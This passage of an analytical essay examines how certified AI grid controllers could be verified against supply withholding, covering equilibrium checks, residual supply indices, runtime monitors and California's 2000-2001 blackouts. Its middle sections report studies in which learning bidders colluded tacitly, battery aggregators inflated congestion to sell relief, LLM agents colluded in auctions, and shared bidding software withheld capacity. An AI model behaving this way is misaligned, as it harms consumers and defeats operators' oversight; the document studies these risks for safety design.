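$$\forall \sigma \in \mathrm{NE}(M_C):\quad G_C(\sigma) \models \varphi'$$

where $M_C$ is a model of the market with controller $C$ in it, $\sigma$ is one combination of owners' strategies, and $\varphi'$ is the specification that limits unserved demand. Computer scientists call this kind of check rational verification.

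If each company can only offer everything or withhold 2,100 MW, the example has three equilibria. In two of them, one company withholds, the other offers everything, and all customers have power. In the third, both choose at random. Each withholds with the probability $q$ that makes the other indifferent between its two options:

$$480{,}000 = 900{,}000\,q + 45{,}000\,(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.51$, so both companies withhold about 26 per cent of the time, and customers lose power each time.

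A verifier doesn't have to predict which of a market's equilibria will occur, because it can check every one, just as it checks every equipment failure. In this example, it would find the equilibrium that leads to blackouts. Critics object that a market may have many equilibria and that no one knows which will occur, which is a serious problem for predicting prices but doesn't prevent this check. The verifier doesn't need exact costs here either, because the two equilibria without random choice are the same for any running cost between zero and $60. But finding every equilibrium of a real market, with dozens of owners and a congested network, is probably beyond current methods.

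A blackout can also happen outside equilibrium. If each company expects the other to offer everything, both withhold, and the operator has to cut off 200 MW of demand. Either company would have earned $900,000 by offering everything, but it learns this only afterwards. A verifier that checked only the two equilibria in which neither company chooses at random would approve this grid.

The verifier could instead check every rationalisable strategy, meaning every strategy that would be a sensible response to *some* belief about the other owners. The grid in the example would then have to withstand both companies withholding, a loss of 4,200 MW instead of 2,100 MW. The verifier could go further and allow any offers at all, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest with their lists of possible behaviours. The two companies might then offer nothing, and the grid would have to withstand the loss of 9,000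 MW. Allowing for more behaviour makes the proof less dependent on a theory of what owners want, but it also means the region needs more spare supply.

### When the controller belongs to a seller

All of this assumes that the certified controller belongs to the system operator, which can only respond to withholding by others. Other AI systems make offers or manage devices for a company that sells into the market. These systems can themselves withhold, so a proof can cover withholding much more directly.

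ARIA's SAGEflex project shows what such a system might look like. The University of Oxford (2025) announced it as a way to coordinate millions of household and community devices across Great Britain. Small changes in how people use these devices could free up as much energy as several big power plants. The university's *SAGEflex* page lists the project as running from February 2025 to May 2026.

SAGEflex used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many software agents improve their decisions by trial and error. PSAL Oxford list its main outputs as a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping the power of their processors. The intended users include system operators and flexibility aggregators, companies that pool customers' devices and sell the ability to shift their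 consumption. Both could run the same software, but only the aggregators would profit from a shortage. The project's description covers network limits and uncertainty but not market conduct.

Suppose an aggregator manages 300,000 electric cars that each charge at 7 kW, for a total of 2,100 MW. One evening when power is scarce, the aggregator could pause them, but it tells the operator that the drivers need the charge. The grid is then as short of power as if a company had idled 2,100 MW of plants. Checking the plans of 300,000 drivers is also much harder than inspecting a plant's boiler.

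A conduct rule could go into the safety specification of the aggregator's controller. The controller receives the available flexibility $a_j(t)$ as an input and chooses the offer $o_j(t)$. The verifier would check that the offer matches the available flexibility in every situation the controller could face, without having to establish anyone's intent or calculate an equilibrium. The proof would have to assume that the company gives the controller honest data. A manager who wanted to withhold flexibility would then have to falsify an input, which leaves a record and looks much more like the deceit that the anti-manipulation rule covers.

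Batteries make the rule harder to write. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi et al., 2026) explains that the cost of using stored energy now is what it could have earned later, and that there is no public fuel price to compare it with. Operators therefore have no clear test for whether a battery is withholding power. A battery that stays idle at six o'clock may be pushing up the price, or it may be saving its charge for a worse shortage at eight, in which case a rule that forced it to sell at six could cause a blackout.

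### Experiments with learning bidders

A company might tell its software only to maximise profit, without ever telling it to withhold supply. Several recent experiments have tested how software behaves when given that goal.

Brock and colleagues modelled 48 identical batteries with a total capacity of 2,400 MW, divided among one to 48 owners. They compared the results with those of a planner who used the batteries to minimise the grid's fuel costs. A single owner charged and discharged the batteries more slowly than the planner, which preserved the gap between low and high prices. This raised both the owner's revenue and the grid's fuel costs. The effect shrank as more owners shared the batteries. Brock and colleagues computed equilibria rather than simulating how companies learn, and they ignored transmission limits.

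*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did simulate learning. In one experiment, 66 generators on a simplified British grid made offers for the next day, and each learned only from its own profit. They ended up offering power at about 1.5 times its cost. On two other test grids, the figure was between 1.07 and 1.29. In a real-time market on the same British grid, generators that raised their offers tended to lose sales to rivals. Offers fell during training to 1.04 times cost with one learning method and to between 1.24 and 1.40 times with the other three.

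The generators in the day-ahead market didn't need to collude to raise prices. They would all have earned more by offering power at twice its cost, but none could gain by raising its offer alone, and the software never found the joint increase. High offers like these may not involve withholding either. If every generator marks up its cost by the same proportion, the ranking of offers stays the same, so the same plants run and customers pay more without losing power.

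A simulation of local flexibility by Pan and colleagues is closer to what an aggregator would do. It models a Swiss distribution network whose operator pays battery aggregators to relieve an overloaded line. The aggregators kept their prices near the minimum, but they learned to plan their charging so that it added to the load on the line, and the operator then had to pay them to relieve more congestion. The share of periods in which the operator had to buy flexibility rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent with 24 aggregators, and from 4.9 to 15.4 per cent with 34.

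A must-offer obligation might not have caught this, because the aggregators' profit came from creating the need for the flexibility they sold. A monitor that excluded the extra charging from the baseline largely removed the effect, so a specification could address this behaviour, but only if its author had foreseen it. Pan and colleagues caution that the learned strategies are not predictions of how real companies would behave.

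Other experiments test for tacit collusion, in which sellers coordinate without any agreement. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four generator agents with a total capacity of 157 MW to serve demand of between 66 and 96 MW. They ran 18 versions of the market, varying demand, differences in cost, and whether the lines had limits. Each agent trained over 100,000 rounds and saw its own output and profit and the prices across the network. Prices were only modestly above the competitive level when the lines had no limits, but much higher when they did.

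Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested whether the agents were colluding by taking three suspicious cases and forcing one agent in each to pursue its own short-term profit. In two cases with low demand, the other agents lowered their offers, which cut that agent's profit, and later raised them again. This punishment disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' memory and most of the weight they gave future profit. In the third case, which had higher demand, the other agents didn't punish the one that was forced to change, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high price to the limits on the lines.

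This is fairly good evidence of collusion within the simulation, but it doesn't show that rival companies' software would collude. During training, the part of the algorithm that scores each agent's decisions could use information about the whole market, which competitors wouldn't normally share. Removing memory didn't consistently lower offers either, so collusion explains only part of the high prices, even in the two low-demand cases.

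*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the wider literature, gives further reasons for doubt. Some simple learning algorithms don't collude if they try new prices often enough, and strategies that collude in one simulated market tend to break down in another. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested their agents in the same markets in which they had trained them, so the collusion they found might not carry over to other markets.

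Language models can collude too. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes simulated auctions with five buyers and five sellers, run on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Mixing the two models among the sellers didn't always make collusion less likely. The auctions didn't involve electricity, and in some of them sellers could message each other.

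### Evidence from real batteries

Records of real offers avoid the artificial conditions of a simulation, but they are harder to interpret. *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined offers from July 2023 to October 2024 and found a strong correlation between price spikes and withheld battery capacity. The correlation may be a sign of market power, but it doesn't prove it, because an honest operator who expects a spike would also raise its offers to save charge for it.

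*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) provides a more convincing test, using Australian data. Many battery owners there let an outside provider's software calculate their offers. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, are used for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose provider is known. Eschenbaum estimated the value of each battery's stored energy, lowered the offer price of its withheld capacity, and recalculated the market outcome. This identified forgone sales that would have been profitable for the owner.

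Batteries passed up such sales in the evening peak when selling would have reduced the profits of other companies' batteries on the same software. The offers fitted a model in which the software weighted those companies' profits about as heavily as the owner's. This happened only where one software provider handled more than roughly 30 per cent of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. Eschenbaum checked this by comparing these batteries with 500 matched groups that used different software, and none of the groups explained the offers as well.

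The estimated cost to consumers is modest, about $5.5 million a year, and the study concerns prices, not blackouts. The results also depend on how accurately Eschenbaum estimated the value of stored energy. Even so, the study is the best evidence here that automated bidding can lead real sellers to hold back supply for the benefit of their rivals. It doesn't show that anyone designed the software to do this, and an investigator applying the intent test might not find anyone to accuse.

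For a certified bidding controller, the specification could require that one owner's offers never depend on another owner's private data. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets of inputs to the software, each containing the owner's own data, public data and other owners' private data:

$$x_{\text{own}} = x'_{\text{own}} \ \wedge\ x_{\text{public}} = x'_{\text{public}} \ \Rightarrow\ o(x) = o(x')$$

A verifier could check this from the program itself, which nobody can do with a human trader. But the rule wouldn't stop copies of the same program from responding to public information in the same way. Eschenbaum found that offers from batteries with the same provider moved together even more closely after a July 2025 reform in Australia made more data on batteries' stored energy public.

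## The case for guarding against lost supply whatever the motive

An intermediate position is to keep the safety specification physical, with limits on frequency, voltage, line loading and unserved demand, but widen the environment assumption. The proof would then also cover the loss of everything one owner controls, whatever the reason.

Nobody appears to have proposed this for a certified controller, but it combines two routine practices. Engineers plan for the loss of equipment, and market monitors calculate whether a region could meet demand without a given company's plants.

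### From one component to one owner

NERC's *TPL-001-5.1* sets out the N-1 rule for North America's high-voltage network. Planners simulate the loss of one generator, line or transformer. The system has to stay stable, with voltages and line loadings within their limits, and planners may not count on disconnecting any customers except those the fault itself cuts off. A footnote allows small exceptions, of up to 75 MW in the United States, after an open consultation. The ban on disconnecting customers also applies when a generator fails, the operator has time to adjust, and a second component then fails.

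The standard also lists "extreme events", which planners must study, though it doesn't forbid cutting off customers when they happen. These include the loss of every unit at a power station, and the loss of two stations through a shared cause, such as a failed gas pipeline, a wildfire, a cyber attack, or a problem with nuclear plants of similar design. Common ownership can also cause the loss of several stations at once. It isn't on the list, but a catch-all entry for events suggested by operating experience could cover it.

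To extend N-1 to owners, let $u_i$ be the capacity of generating unit $i$ and $L$ the supply that goes missing. The two assumptions are

$$E_{\text{unit}}:\ L \le \max_i u_i \qquad\qquad E_{\text{owner}}:\ L \le \max_j \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{units of } j} u_i$$

The proof has the same form but a higher limit. Since it covers every loss up to that limit, it also covers the case where an owner withholds a third of its plants. NERC wrote its standard to test the transmission network, not to ensure that a region has enough power plants, so the extension applies the same form of rule to adequacy.

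A breakdown comes without notice, so replacement supply has to respond within seconds, but an owner can withhold supply simply by leaving plants out of the offers it submits hours ahead. If the small grid described earlier, whose batteries could cover a sudden loss of 1,500 MW, lost 4,500 MW at once, its frequency would fall below 59.5 hertz in about half a second. Holding enough fast reserve to prevent this would be extravagant. A more practical specification would require fast reserve to cover the loss of the largest unit, and slower replacement, with some hours' notice, to cover the loss of all the largest owner's plants. If a company shut all its plants in the same minute, the service guarantee would fail and relays would cut off customers to save the grid, but the company would be very easy to catch.

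### The residual supply index

In the earlier example, evening demand is 30,000 MW, plants can supply 34,000 MW, and two companies own 4,500 MW each. Suppose the largest single unit is 1,100 MW. If it fails, 32,900 MW remain, which covers demand and the 2,000 MW of reserve that the operator wants, so supply comfortably meets the ordinary N-1 rule. If all of either company's plants are unavailable, only 29,500 MW remain, and the operator is 500 MW short of demand even if it uses up its reserve.

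Market monitors express this comparison as a ratio, the residual supply index. With $S$ for total supply, $P_j$ for the supply of owner $j$ and $D$ for demand,

$$\text{RSI}_j = \frac{S - P_j}{D}$$

An owner with an index below 1 is a pivotal supplier, meaning the operator can't meet demand without it. Each of the two companies has an index of 29,500 / 30,000, or 0.983.

Anjali Sheffrin, of the California ISO's market analysis department, explained to FERC why the residual supply index works better than market share. A company with less than a fifth of the market can still push up prices when supply is tight. Sheffrin (2002) also pointed out, in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, that a yes-or-no test for pivotal suppliers misses owners who are not quite pivotal but still have some power over the price. Her version of the index adds the operator's reserve purchases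 to demand and leaves out capacity that the owner has already sold under contract. For California's peak hour, the index was 0.86 in 2000, 0.96 in 2001 and 0.94 in 2002.

Slides from the same operator, CAISO (2019), extend the formula to several owners who withhold together:

$$\text{RSI}_n = \frac{S - \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i}{D}$$

Without both companies, the region in the example has 25,000 MW, and the index is 0.833.

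| What the region loses | Supply left | Supply left ÷ demand | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unit (1,100 MW) | 32,900 MW | 1.097 | none |
| One large owner (4,500 MW) | 29,500 MW | 0.983 | 500 MW |
| Both large owners (9,000 MW) | 25,000 MW | 0.833 | 5,000 MW |

### How operators use pivotal-supplier tests

PJM runs the grid and wholesale markets for 13 American states and the District of Columbia. When a congested line shields part of its region from outside competition, PJM applies a three-pivotal-supplier test, which checks whether other sellers could meet the need without a given seller and its two largest competitors. If not, the seller fails, which doesn't mean it has done anything wrong. PJM then checks whether the seller's offer exceeds a competitive level and whether it would move the price. If both are true, PJM replaces the offer with one based on the plant's costs.

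This remedy lowers the price of power but doesn't increase the supply. An offer cap can cut a $900 offer to $50, but an owner who declares the plant out of service has made no offer to cap. The cap doesn't fully control prices either. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, notes in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that some owners who fail the test still exercise market power, partly through inflexible operating terms in their offers.

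The same report applied a pivotal-supplier test to PJM's whole day-ahead market and found an uncompetitive structure on 95.3 per cent of days in 2025. PJM has no rule that limits offers in that situation. The monitor still judged the year's energy prices competitive, because the plants that set them mostly offered close to cost. Some sellers' behaviour nevertheless amounted to economic withholding. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reached the same verdict for the first half of 2026 and attributed 8.8 per cent of that period's price rise to market power.

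Sellers who could have forced up the price on nearly every day of the year mostly didn't, which gives a regulator deciding whether to cap offers a reason to be careful with the test. The California ISO (CAISO) gives a similar reason. It tests other areas of the western market when transfer limits isolate them, but treats its own area as competitive by default. CAISO's *Price Formation Enhancements* (2026), a July proposal, would keep that default because the test counts only imports the market has accepted, not other import offers that could replace withheld supply. It also reports an objection from Scott Harvey, a member of CAISO's market surveillance committee, that failing the test doesn't show that anyone withheld power or that prices were uncompetitive.

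Harvey's point has much less force against a safety specification. A needless cap takes money from an honest seller, whereas reserve guards against what an owner could do, just as engineers plan for the loss of a transformer before it shows any fault. The treatment of imports matters more. If neighbouring regions could reliably send another 500 MW, the one-owner gap in the example would disappear without any new plant. But a neighbour may be short on the same hot evening, so a cautious specification would count only firmly committed imports. CAISO worries about undercounting imports in a price test, but in a proof it is the safer error.

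### What it would take to close the gap

Sheffrin suggests using the index to find out, among other things, how much reserve a competitive market needs. Her proposed screen, with figures she offered only for discussion, allowed a supplier's index to fall below 1.10 in no more than 5 per cent of hours. She set the threshold 0.10 above 1 to allow for possible collusion. All five large suppliers in California's market in 2000 failed, with the index too low in 19.5 to 23.3 per cent of hours. When she simulated the market with an extra 5,050 MW, about a tenth of peak demand, the range fell to between 4.3 and 5.9 per cent, and two of the five passed.

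In the example, the region needs another 500 MW to get through the loss of one company and 5,000 MW to get through the loss of both. PJM's capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available in a future year, give a rough idea of the cost. PJM reports buying 134,376 MW in the 2026/2027 auction, and the market monitor's figures imply that customers will pay about $16.1 billion for it, or around $120,000 per megawatt for the year. At this price, 500 MW would cost $60 million a year and 5,000 MW $600 million. If the region's average demand is 20,000 MW, the smaller purchase would add about 34 cents to each megawatt-hour and the larger one about $3.40.

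These figures are probably too low. All sellers in such an auction receive the same price, so buying more capacity can raise the payment for every megawatt. Monitoring Analytics calculated that including data centres' existing and forecast demand raised total payments in the same auction by 82 per cent. The extra capacity may also be unavailable. PJM's next auction, for 2027/2028, fell more than 6,500 MW short of PJM's reliability target, even without a request for extra capacity to guard against withholding.

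The extra capacity also has to belong to someone other than the pivotal supplier, or it gives no protection against that supplier. Suppose one of the two large companies builds the 500 MW plant. Total supply rises to 34,500 MW, but the company now controls 5,000 MW, so the region still has 29,500 MW without it and the index doesn't change. This is a serious problem where a few companies own most of the plants. PJM found that its whole region failed the three-supplier test in the 2026/2027 auction, so it limited the offers of all existing plants.

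The region could close the gap without building new plants if the two large companies sold some of theirs. If each sold 500 MW of capacity to small rivals, the region could lose either company's supply and still have 30,000 MW. For the region to have that much after losing both, each company would have to sell 2,500 MW, more than half of what it owns.

An operator can also reduce demand. PJM's market monitor wants large new data centres either to bring their own power plants or to accept being the first to lose supply. An operator with 500 MW of customers who had accepted that condition could lose the supply from one of the two companies without cutting off anyone who hadn't agreed to it. A must-offer obligation would address the withholding itself, but its effect would depend on how well it was enforced.

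An owner can still have a reason to withhold supply even when the region can manage without it. In the example, the price jumps from $60 to $250 once offers fall below 32,000 MW. After rivals add 500 MW, a large company has to withhold just over 2,500 MW to cause the jump. It would then earn about $400,000 an hour on the rest, compared with $45,000 if it offered everything. To stop either large company from moving the price alone, the region needs 2,500 MW of new supply, not 500. Sheffrin's version of the index would give the 2,500 MW figure because it counts the 2,000 MW of reserve as demand.

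### Watching the assumption while the controller runs

Whatever limit the author chooses, supply and ownership change daily, so the run-time checks that Dalrymple calls for have to cover both.

The control room already receives most of the measurements needed for the owner version of N-1: the offers for each coming hour, the outages that owners have declared, the demand forecast and the available imports. The check also needs a list of who controls which plants, which instruments can't supply. Companies own plants through subsidiaries, and some have a trading firm make their offers. Eschenbaum's results suggest that Australian batteries using the same bidding software can also behave partly as if one company owned them. "Owner" here should probably mean whoever decides what a plant offers.

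Let $S(h)$ be the supply that could be available in hour $h$, $P_{\max}(h)$ the part of it under the largest owner's control, and $D(h)$ the forecast demand. The monitor calculates

$$M(h) = S(h) - P_{\max}(h) - D(h)$$

for every hour as far ahead as the slowest plant takes to start. Two alarms make sense. The first goes off when $M(h)$ drops below zero, which means that customers could lose power if the largest owner withheld everything. No one need have withheld anything yet. In the example, $M(h)$ for the evening peak is −500 MW even if both companies intend to offer every plant they have. The second goes off when actual offers no longer cover demand and reserve.

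Suppose the region also has an old 500 MW steam plant, not counted in the 34,000 MW, that belongs to a small owner. It normally stands cold and needs twelve hours to warm up, so the operator has to order the start by six in the morning to have it ready for a peak at six in the evening. The operator has plenty of time to do that if an owner leaves plants out of the offers due around midday the day before. But if an owner reports a boiler leak at two in the afternoon, the peak is only four hours away, and the steam plant can't help until two in the morning. An operator that waits for the second alarm may therefore find that only batteries, fast gas turbines and customers willing to cut their use can still respond.

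The requirement can be stated for every length of warning. Let $L(\tau)$ be the largest loss that could appear with only $\tau$ hours' notice, and $R(\tau)$ the spare and replacement supply that would be running within that time:

$$L(\tau) \le R(\tau) \quad \text{for all } \tau$$

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most safety filters for self-driving cars check for immediate dangers such as collisions. It adds a check that each high-level command leaves the rest of the journey feasible within the remaining budget. Similarly, a grid controller that decides at six in the morning not to warm up the steam plant breaks no physical limit at that moment, but it may make a blackout twelve hours later unavoidable.

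The operator therefore has to act on the first alarm, when it knows only that one company could cause a shortage. On most such evenings nobody will withhold supply, and the fuel will be wasted. If one owner is pivotal on most days, the precaution becomes routine. For a sense of scale, PJM's uplift payments came to $765 million in 2025. They mainly compensate plants that PJM orders to run when market prices don't cover their costs, though PJM makes them for many reasons. Relying on market prices for the warning would be cheaper, but the consultancy GDS Associates argues that California's real-time prices don't rise early enough before reserve shortages to draw in more supply.

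If these measures fail, the controller falls back on load shedding, as in the earlier scheme with two guarantees. The standard design for such a switch is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller with verified behaviour takes over from a more capable one when safety conditions are threatened. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the capable controller may act only while monitors certify that the system is in a region where safety can be enforced. Engineers can produce parts of such a system automatically. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) shows how to derive a run-time check of a controller's actions from its formal description, and how to find a safe action when the check rejects the proposed one.

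A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that deals largely with robots, warns that one faulty sensor or model can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. On a grid, the shared weakness could be a common owner. If the company withholding supply also owns the emergency plants, it may withhold their output too by claiming faults such as boiler leaks. The operator should therefore check who owns its fallback plants as carefully as it checks their start-up times.

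### Choosing how many owners to guard against

If every owner withholds all its power, no controller can supply any customers. The specification's author has to decide how many owners the grid should be able to lose at once, because physics doesn't determine that number.

Market experts haven't agreed on how many suppliers a test should remove either. PJM's test removes three at a time, while Sheffrin removed one and added a 10 per cent margin for collusion. In a 2013 report quoted in *System market power discussion*, the economists Bushnell, Harvey, Hobbs and Oren called a three-supplier test "extremely stringent". They noted that a market can fail it even when small sellers could fully replace the two largest suppliers and most of the third. California's day-ahead market failed such a test in some hours of 2018, and a draft opinion published by CAISO (2019) forecast that the problem would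 grow as supply tightened.

A defender can answer that engineers have long chosen limits of this kind. According to NERC's *Proposed Resource Loss Protection Criteria* (2018), planners had long set the sudden loss that each of North America's separate grids should withstand by using the largest single event that could take out two or more facilities. For the eastern grid, they instead used the largest event of the previous ten years. Neither choice follows from physics, but operators have still found the resulting numbers useful.

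The comparison is fair up to a point, but companies, unlike storms, can read the specification and plan around it. If the grid can survive losing one owner's supply but not two, a merger or an understanding between two owners becomes more valuable. Even after rivals add 2,500 MW, the two companies in the example could raise the price by withholding 2,300 MW each, although customers would keep their power. Someone would also have to recalculate the limit whenever a company bought a plant.

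Whoever sets the limit also has to weigh costs. Suppose an hour without power costs customers $10,000 per megawatt, as in the earlier auction example, and a shortage lasts four hours. Each extra megawatt then saves $40,000 per shortage and costs $120,000 a year, so it pays for itself only if the region needs it on at least three evenings a year. It also helps when two plants genuinely break down at the same time or a forecast is wrong. The 2,500 MW needed to stop either company from moving the price on its own would cost $300 million a year, but each hour at $250 instead of $60 costs customers $5.7 million if they buy all their power at the market price. Preventing about 53 such hours a year would offset that cost. Most of the benefit would then come from lower prices, which a physical specification doesn't address.

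The limit could be lower if it accounted for what owners gain. In the example, the verifier that checked only rationalisable strategies had to allow for a loss of 4,200 MW instead of 9,000 MW. At the auction price, covering the other 4,800 MW would cost about $576 million a year.

One compromise is to allow for contracts. CAISO proposes to subtract the power a supplier needs for its own customers from the amount the supplier is assumed able to withhold, and Sheffrin's index does the same with contracted power. If each large company in the example had sold 2,500 MW in advance, it would count as able to withhold only 2,000 MW. The region could then lose both companies' uncommitted supply and have exactly 30,000 MW left. But a contract only makes shutting a plant expensive and doesn't physically prevent it, so using the lower figure still requires an assumption about motive.

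Extra reserve can also reward the conduct that made it necessary. If plants perform poorly and the operator buys more reserve in response, the price of reserve rises, and the plants' owners may share in the gain. In May 2023, PJM raised its requirement for fast reserve, and its rules now let it schedule more whenever plants perform too poorly to cover the largest single failure. This is close to the intermediate position, since PJM responds to the missing megawatts and not to the reasons for them. Monitoring Analytics (2026) objected that PJM had changed its rules unilaterally, and its annual report lists "unsupported increases in reserve requirements" among PJM's arbitrary ways of raising prices.

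One remedy is to charge the cost to the owners whose size creates the need. In the example, the $60 million for the extra 500 MW would come to about $6,700 a year for each of the 9,000 MW the two companies own together. The charge would give them a reason to sell plants without anyone having to accuse them of wrongdoing. They would object that they were paying for something they hadn't done, and they could cite NERC's principle of neutrality between sellers.

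The intermediate position therefore reduces a theory of how companies behave to a single number that the public can see and debate, and the proof holds for any loss up to that number. But choosing the number well requires an estimate of how often large owners withhold supply at the same time. That estimate has to come from past shortages in which people still argue about whether the missing plants could have run, whereas maintenance records show how often boilers burst.

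## Whether withholding caused California's blackouts

California's crisis of 2000–2001 is unusually well documented, with hourly output data for the large plants, operators' logs and several official investigations. People who cite it often conflate three claims: that plant owners raised prices by withholding power, that they withheld power on the days of the blackouts, and that this withholding caused the blackouts. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, and the evidence for the second is mixed. Whether the third is true depends partly on how far back one traces the causes.

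### A market with fixed retail prices

A 1996 state law opened California's electricity system to competition, and the new markets started in March 1998. The three large utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants. Five suppliers (Duke, Dynegy, Mirant, Reliant, and AES working with Williams) ended up with nearly 17,000 MW, about 38 per cent of the capacity on the ISO's system. The utilities still served most households, and the rules required them to buy the power in short-term markets. They could buy it a day ahead in an auction called the Power Exchange, and the ISO bought any shortfall in real time.

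The state froze retail electricity prices, but wholesale prices could still rise a long way. The retail price left utilities about $60 per megawatt-hour to buy power, roughly twice the expected wholesale price. Wholesale prices averaged between $25 and $40 until May 2000, then climbed to as much as $1,500 in December. A utility that bought 5,000 MW at $300 would have lost $1.2 million every hour.

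*Report on Wholesale Electric Generation Investigation* (2002), by staff of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's utility regulator, records that the ISO cut off customers on 38 days between November 2000 and May 2001. On 31 of those days, it cut off only businesses that had accepted interruptions in return for lower rates. On the other seven (17, 18 and 21 January, 19 and 20 March, and 7 and 8 May 2001), it also ordered rolling blackouts. Californians normally use far less power in those months than in high summer.

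### Whether withholding raised prices

Some of the price rise in the summer of 2000 had nothing to do with withholding. Gas cost more than the year before, demand was higher and neighbouring states sent less power. Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, tried to measure how much these changes explained. They calculated each gas plant's running cost from its known efficiency and the market price of gas, then ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive. The running cost of the last plant needed to meet demand gave a benchmark, the price that a perfectly competitive market would have produced.

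The benchmark also included the cost of pollution permits. Plants around Los Angeles had to hold a permit for each pound of nitrogen oxides they emitted, and permit prices rose sharply that summer. The dirtiest plants emitted up to 50 times as much per megawatt-hour as the cleanest. At $25 a pound, permits add $100 per megawatt-hour for a plant that emits four pounds, and $2 for one that emits a fiftieth as much. Permits raised the benchmark a good deal, especially towards the end of the summer.

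A large gap between the benchmark and actual prices remained for most of the summer. Joskow and Kahn (2001) attributed this gap to market power and related market flaws in the version they circulated a year before the final one. In the final version, they did so only "tentatively".

Prices can rise above cost even in a competitive market once every plant is running at full capacity, so a high price alone doesn't prove withholding. Joskow and Kahn therefore checked each plant's output in the high-priced hours. A significant amount of capacity had produced much less than it could have sold at a profit, and the reserves the ISO had bought didn't account for the difference. Either the plants had unusual operating problems or their owners were withholding output.

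One supplier showed no significant sign of withholding. It had apparently sold most of its output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price. This is what one would expect if owners were responding to incentives, since selling power in advance doesn't make boilers break down less often, but the evidence comes from only one company.

Southern California Edison, a utility that was buying power at these prices, commissioned Joskow and Kahn's research. The research's best-known critics, Scott Harvey and William Hogan, also had clients with a stake in the question, including Mirant, Reliant and Williams. They argued that other reasonable assumptions could change the results, and that settling the question would require examining the reasons for every outage and every decision not to run a plant. Joskow and Kahn replied that Harvey and Hogan had listed uncertainties but never combined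 them into an estimate of their own.

The reply is fair for average prices, since an estimate for a whole summer can be roughly right despite some errors about individual plants. Harvey and Hogan's objection is much stronger when the question is why one plant stood idle during one blackout.

The CPUC's staff summarised work by other researchers, some with access to confidential data, who reached similar conclusions about prices. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak attributed nearly 60 per cent of the rise in electricity prices in summer 2000 to market power. Hildebrandt, an analyst at the ISO, attributed 30 per cent of the ISO's energy costs between May 2000 and March 2001 to market power. Sheffrin found that between May and November 2000 the five large owners held back offers from the real-time market 30 per cent of the time and offered power above cost 60 per cent of the time. Her figures suggest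 that economic withholding was more common than physical withholding, at least before the winter.

In late 2000, FERC attributed nearly all of the summer's price increase to supply, demand and badly designed rules, though CPUC staff disputed this within weeks. In 2003, FERC's own staff compared what certain sellers had paid for gas and other inputs with the spot prices of May to early October 2000, and found that the costs didn't appear to support the prices. Prices had reached the ISO's cap even as the cap fell from $750 to $500 and then to $250.

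It is therefore reasonable to accept that market power, including some withholding, raised prices in 2000. But Joskow and Kahn's data end in September of that year, about three and a half months before the first of the seven blackout days. They judged that the market had stopped functioning normally by late 2000, so their findings about a hot August, when it still worked, can't simply be applied to January 2001.

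### Idle plants on the blackout days

The CPUC's staff looked at the blackouts directly. They took the five suppliers' plants of at least 50 MW, 16,630 MW in all, and calculated the unused power for each hour in which the ISO had cut customers off:

$$\text{unused} = K - O - R - G$$

Here $K$ is the plants' full capacity, $O$ is the part their owners reported out of service, $R$ is the part the ISO had bought as reserve, and $G$ is what the plants produced. The staff accepted every reported outage as genuine.

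They then estimated how many blackout hours the unused power would have prevented. They assumed that power in each half of the state went first to customers there, and that any surplus in the South could go north over Path 15, the main transmission link between the two, as long as 200 MW of its capacity stayed free for safety. Under these assumptions, full output would have avoided all 16 blackout hours in Southern California and 15 of the 23 (65 per cent) in Northern California.

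The northern hours differ greatly from one another:

| Date (2001) | Blackout hours in the North | Customers' demand cut (MW) | Unused power that could have reached them (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | 3 | 500 | 46–65 |
| 18 January | 3 | 500–1,000 | 4–51 |
| 21 January | 1 | 101 | 8 |
| 19 March | 6 | 199–496 | 295–825 |
| 20 March | 6 | 149–248 | 505–768 |
| 7 May | 2 | 149 | 394–770 |
| 8 May | 2 | 198 | 922–978 |

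None of the cuts in the seven January hours was avoidable, and they were by far the deepest. If each entry counts as a full hour, the unused power would have covered about 52 per cent of the energy that northern customers went without, less than the headline 65 per cent.

The owners and the ISO objected to the study, and the staff revised it in the *Supplement to the California Public Utilities Commission Staff's Wholesale Generator Investigation Report* (2003). The staff compared the ISO's outage records with notes from their own plant inspections and allowed for the time a plant needs to start after a repair. The number of avoidable hours fell to 14 of 16 in the South and 10 of 23 in the North.

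The supplement also stated that the staff hadn't tried to establish why each plant was idle in each hour, and hadn't blamed anyone for a particular blackout. But a chapter of the original study said that the suppliers bore considerable responsibility for the blackouts. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), the CPUC's general counsel went further and told a state senate committee that the only imaginable reason for leaving plants idle was to drive up the price. The staff's method couldn't support that claim, because it measured idle megawatts and didn't test for motive.

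FERC's staff reviewed the same seven days and seemingly reached the opposite conclusion, reporting in March 2003 that there had been no material withholding on any of them (FERC 2003). But they hadn't examined whether the reported outages were legitimate or whether owners had priced their plants out of the market. They also made no finding about physical withholding on other days of the crisis, and described the review as less than exhaustive.

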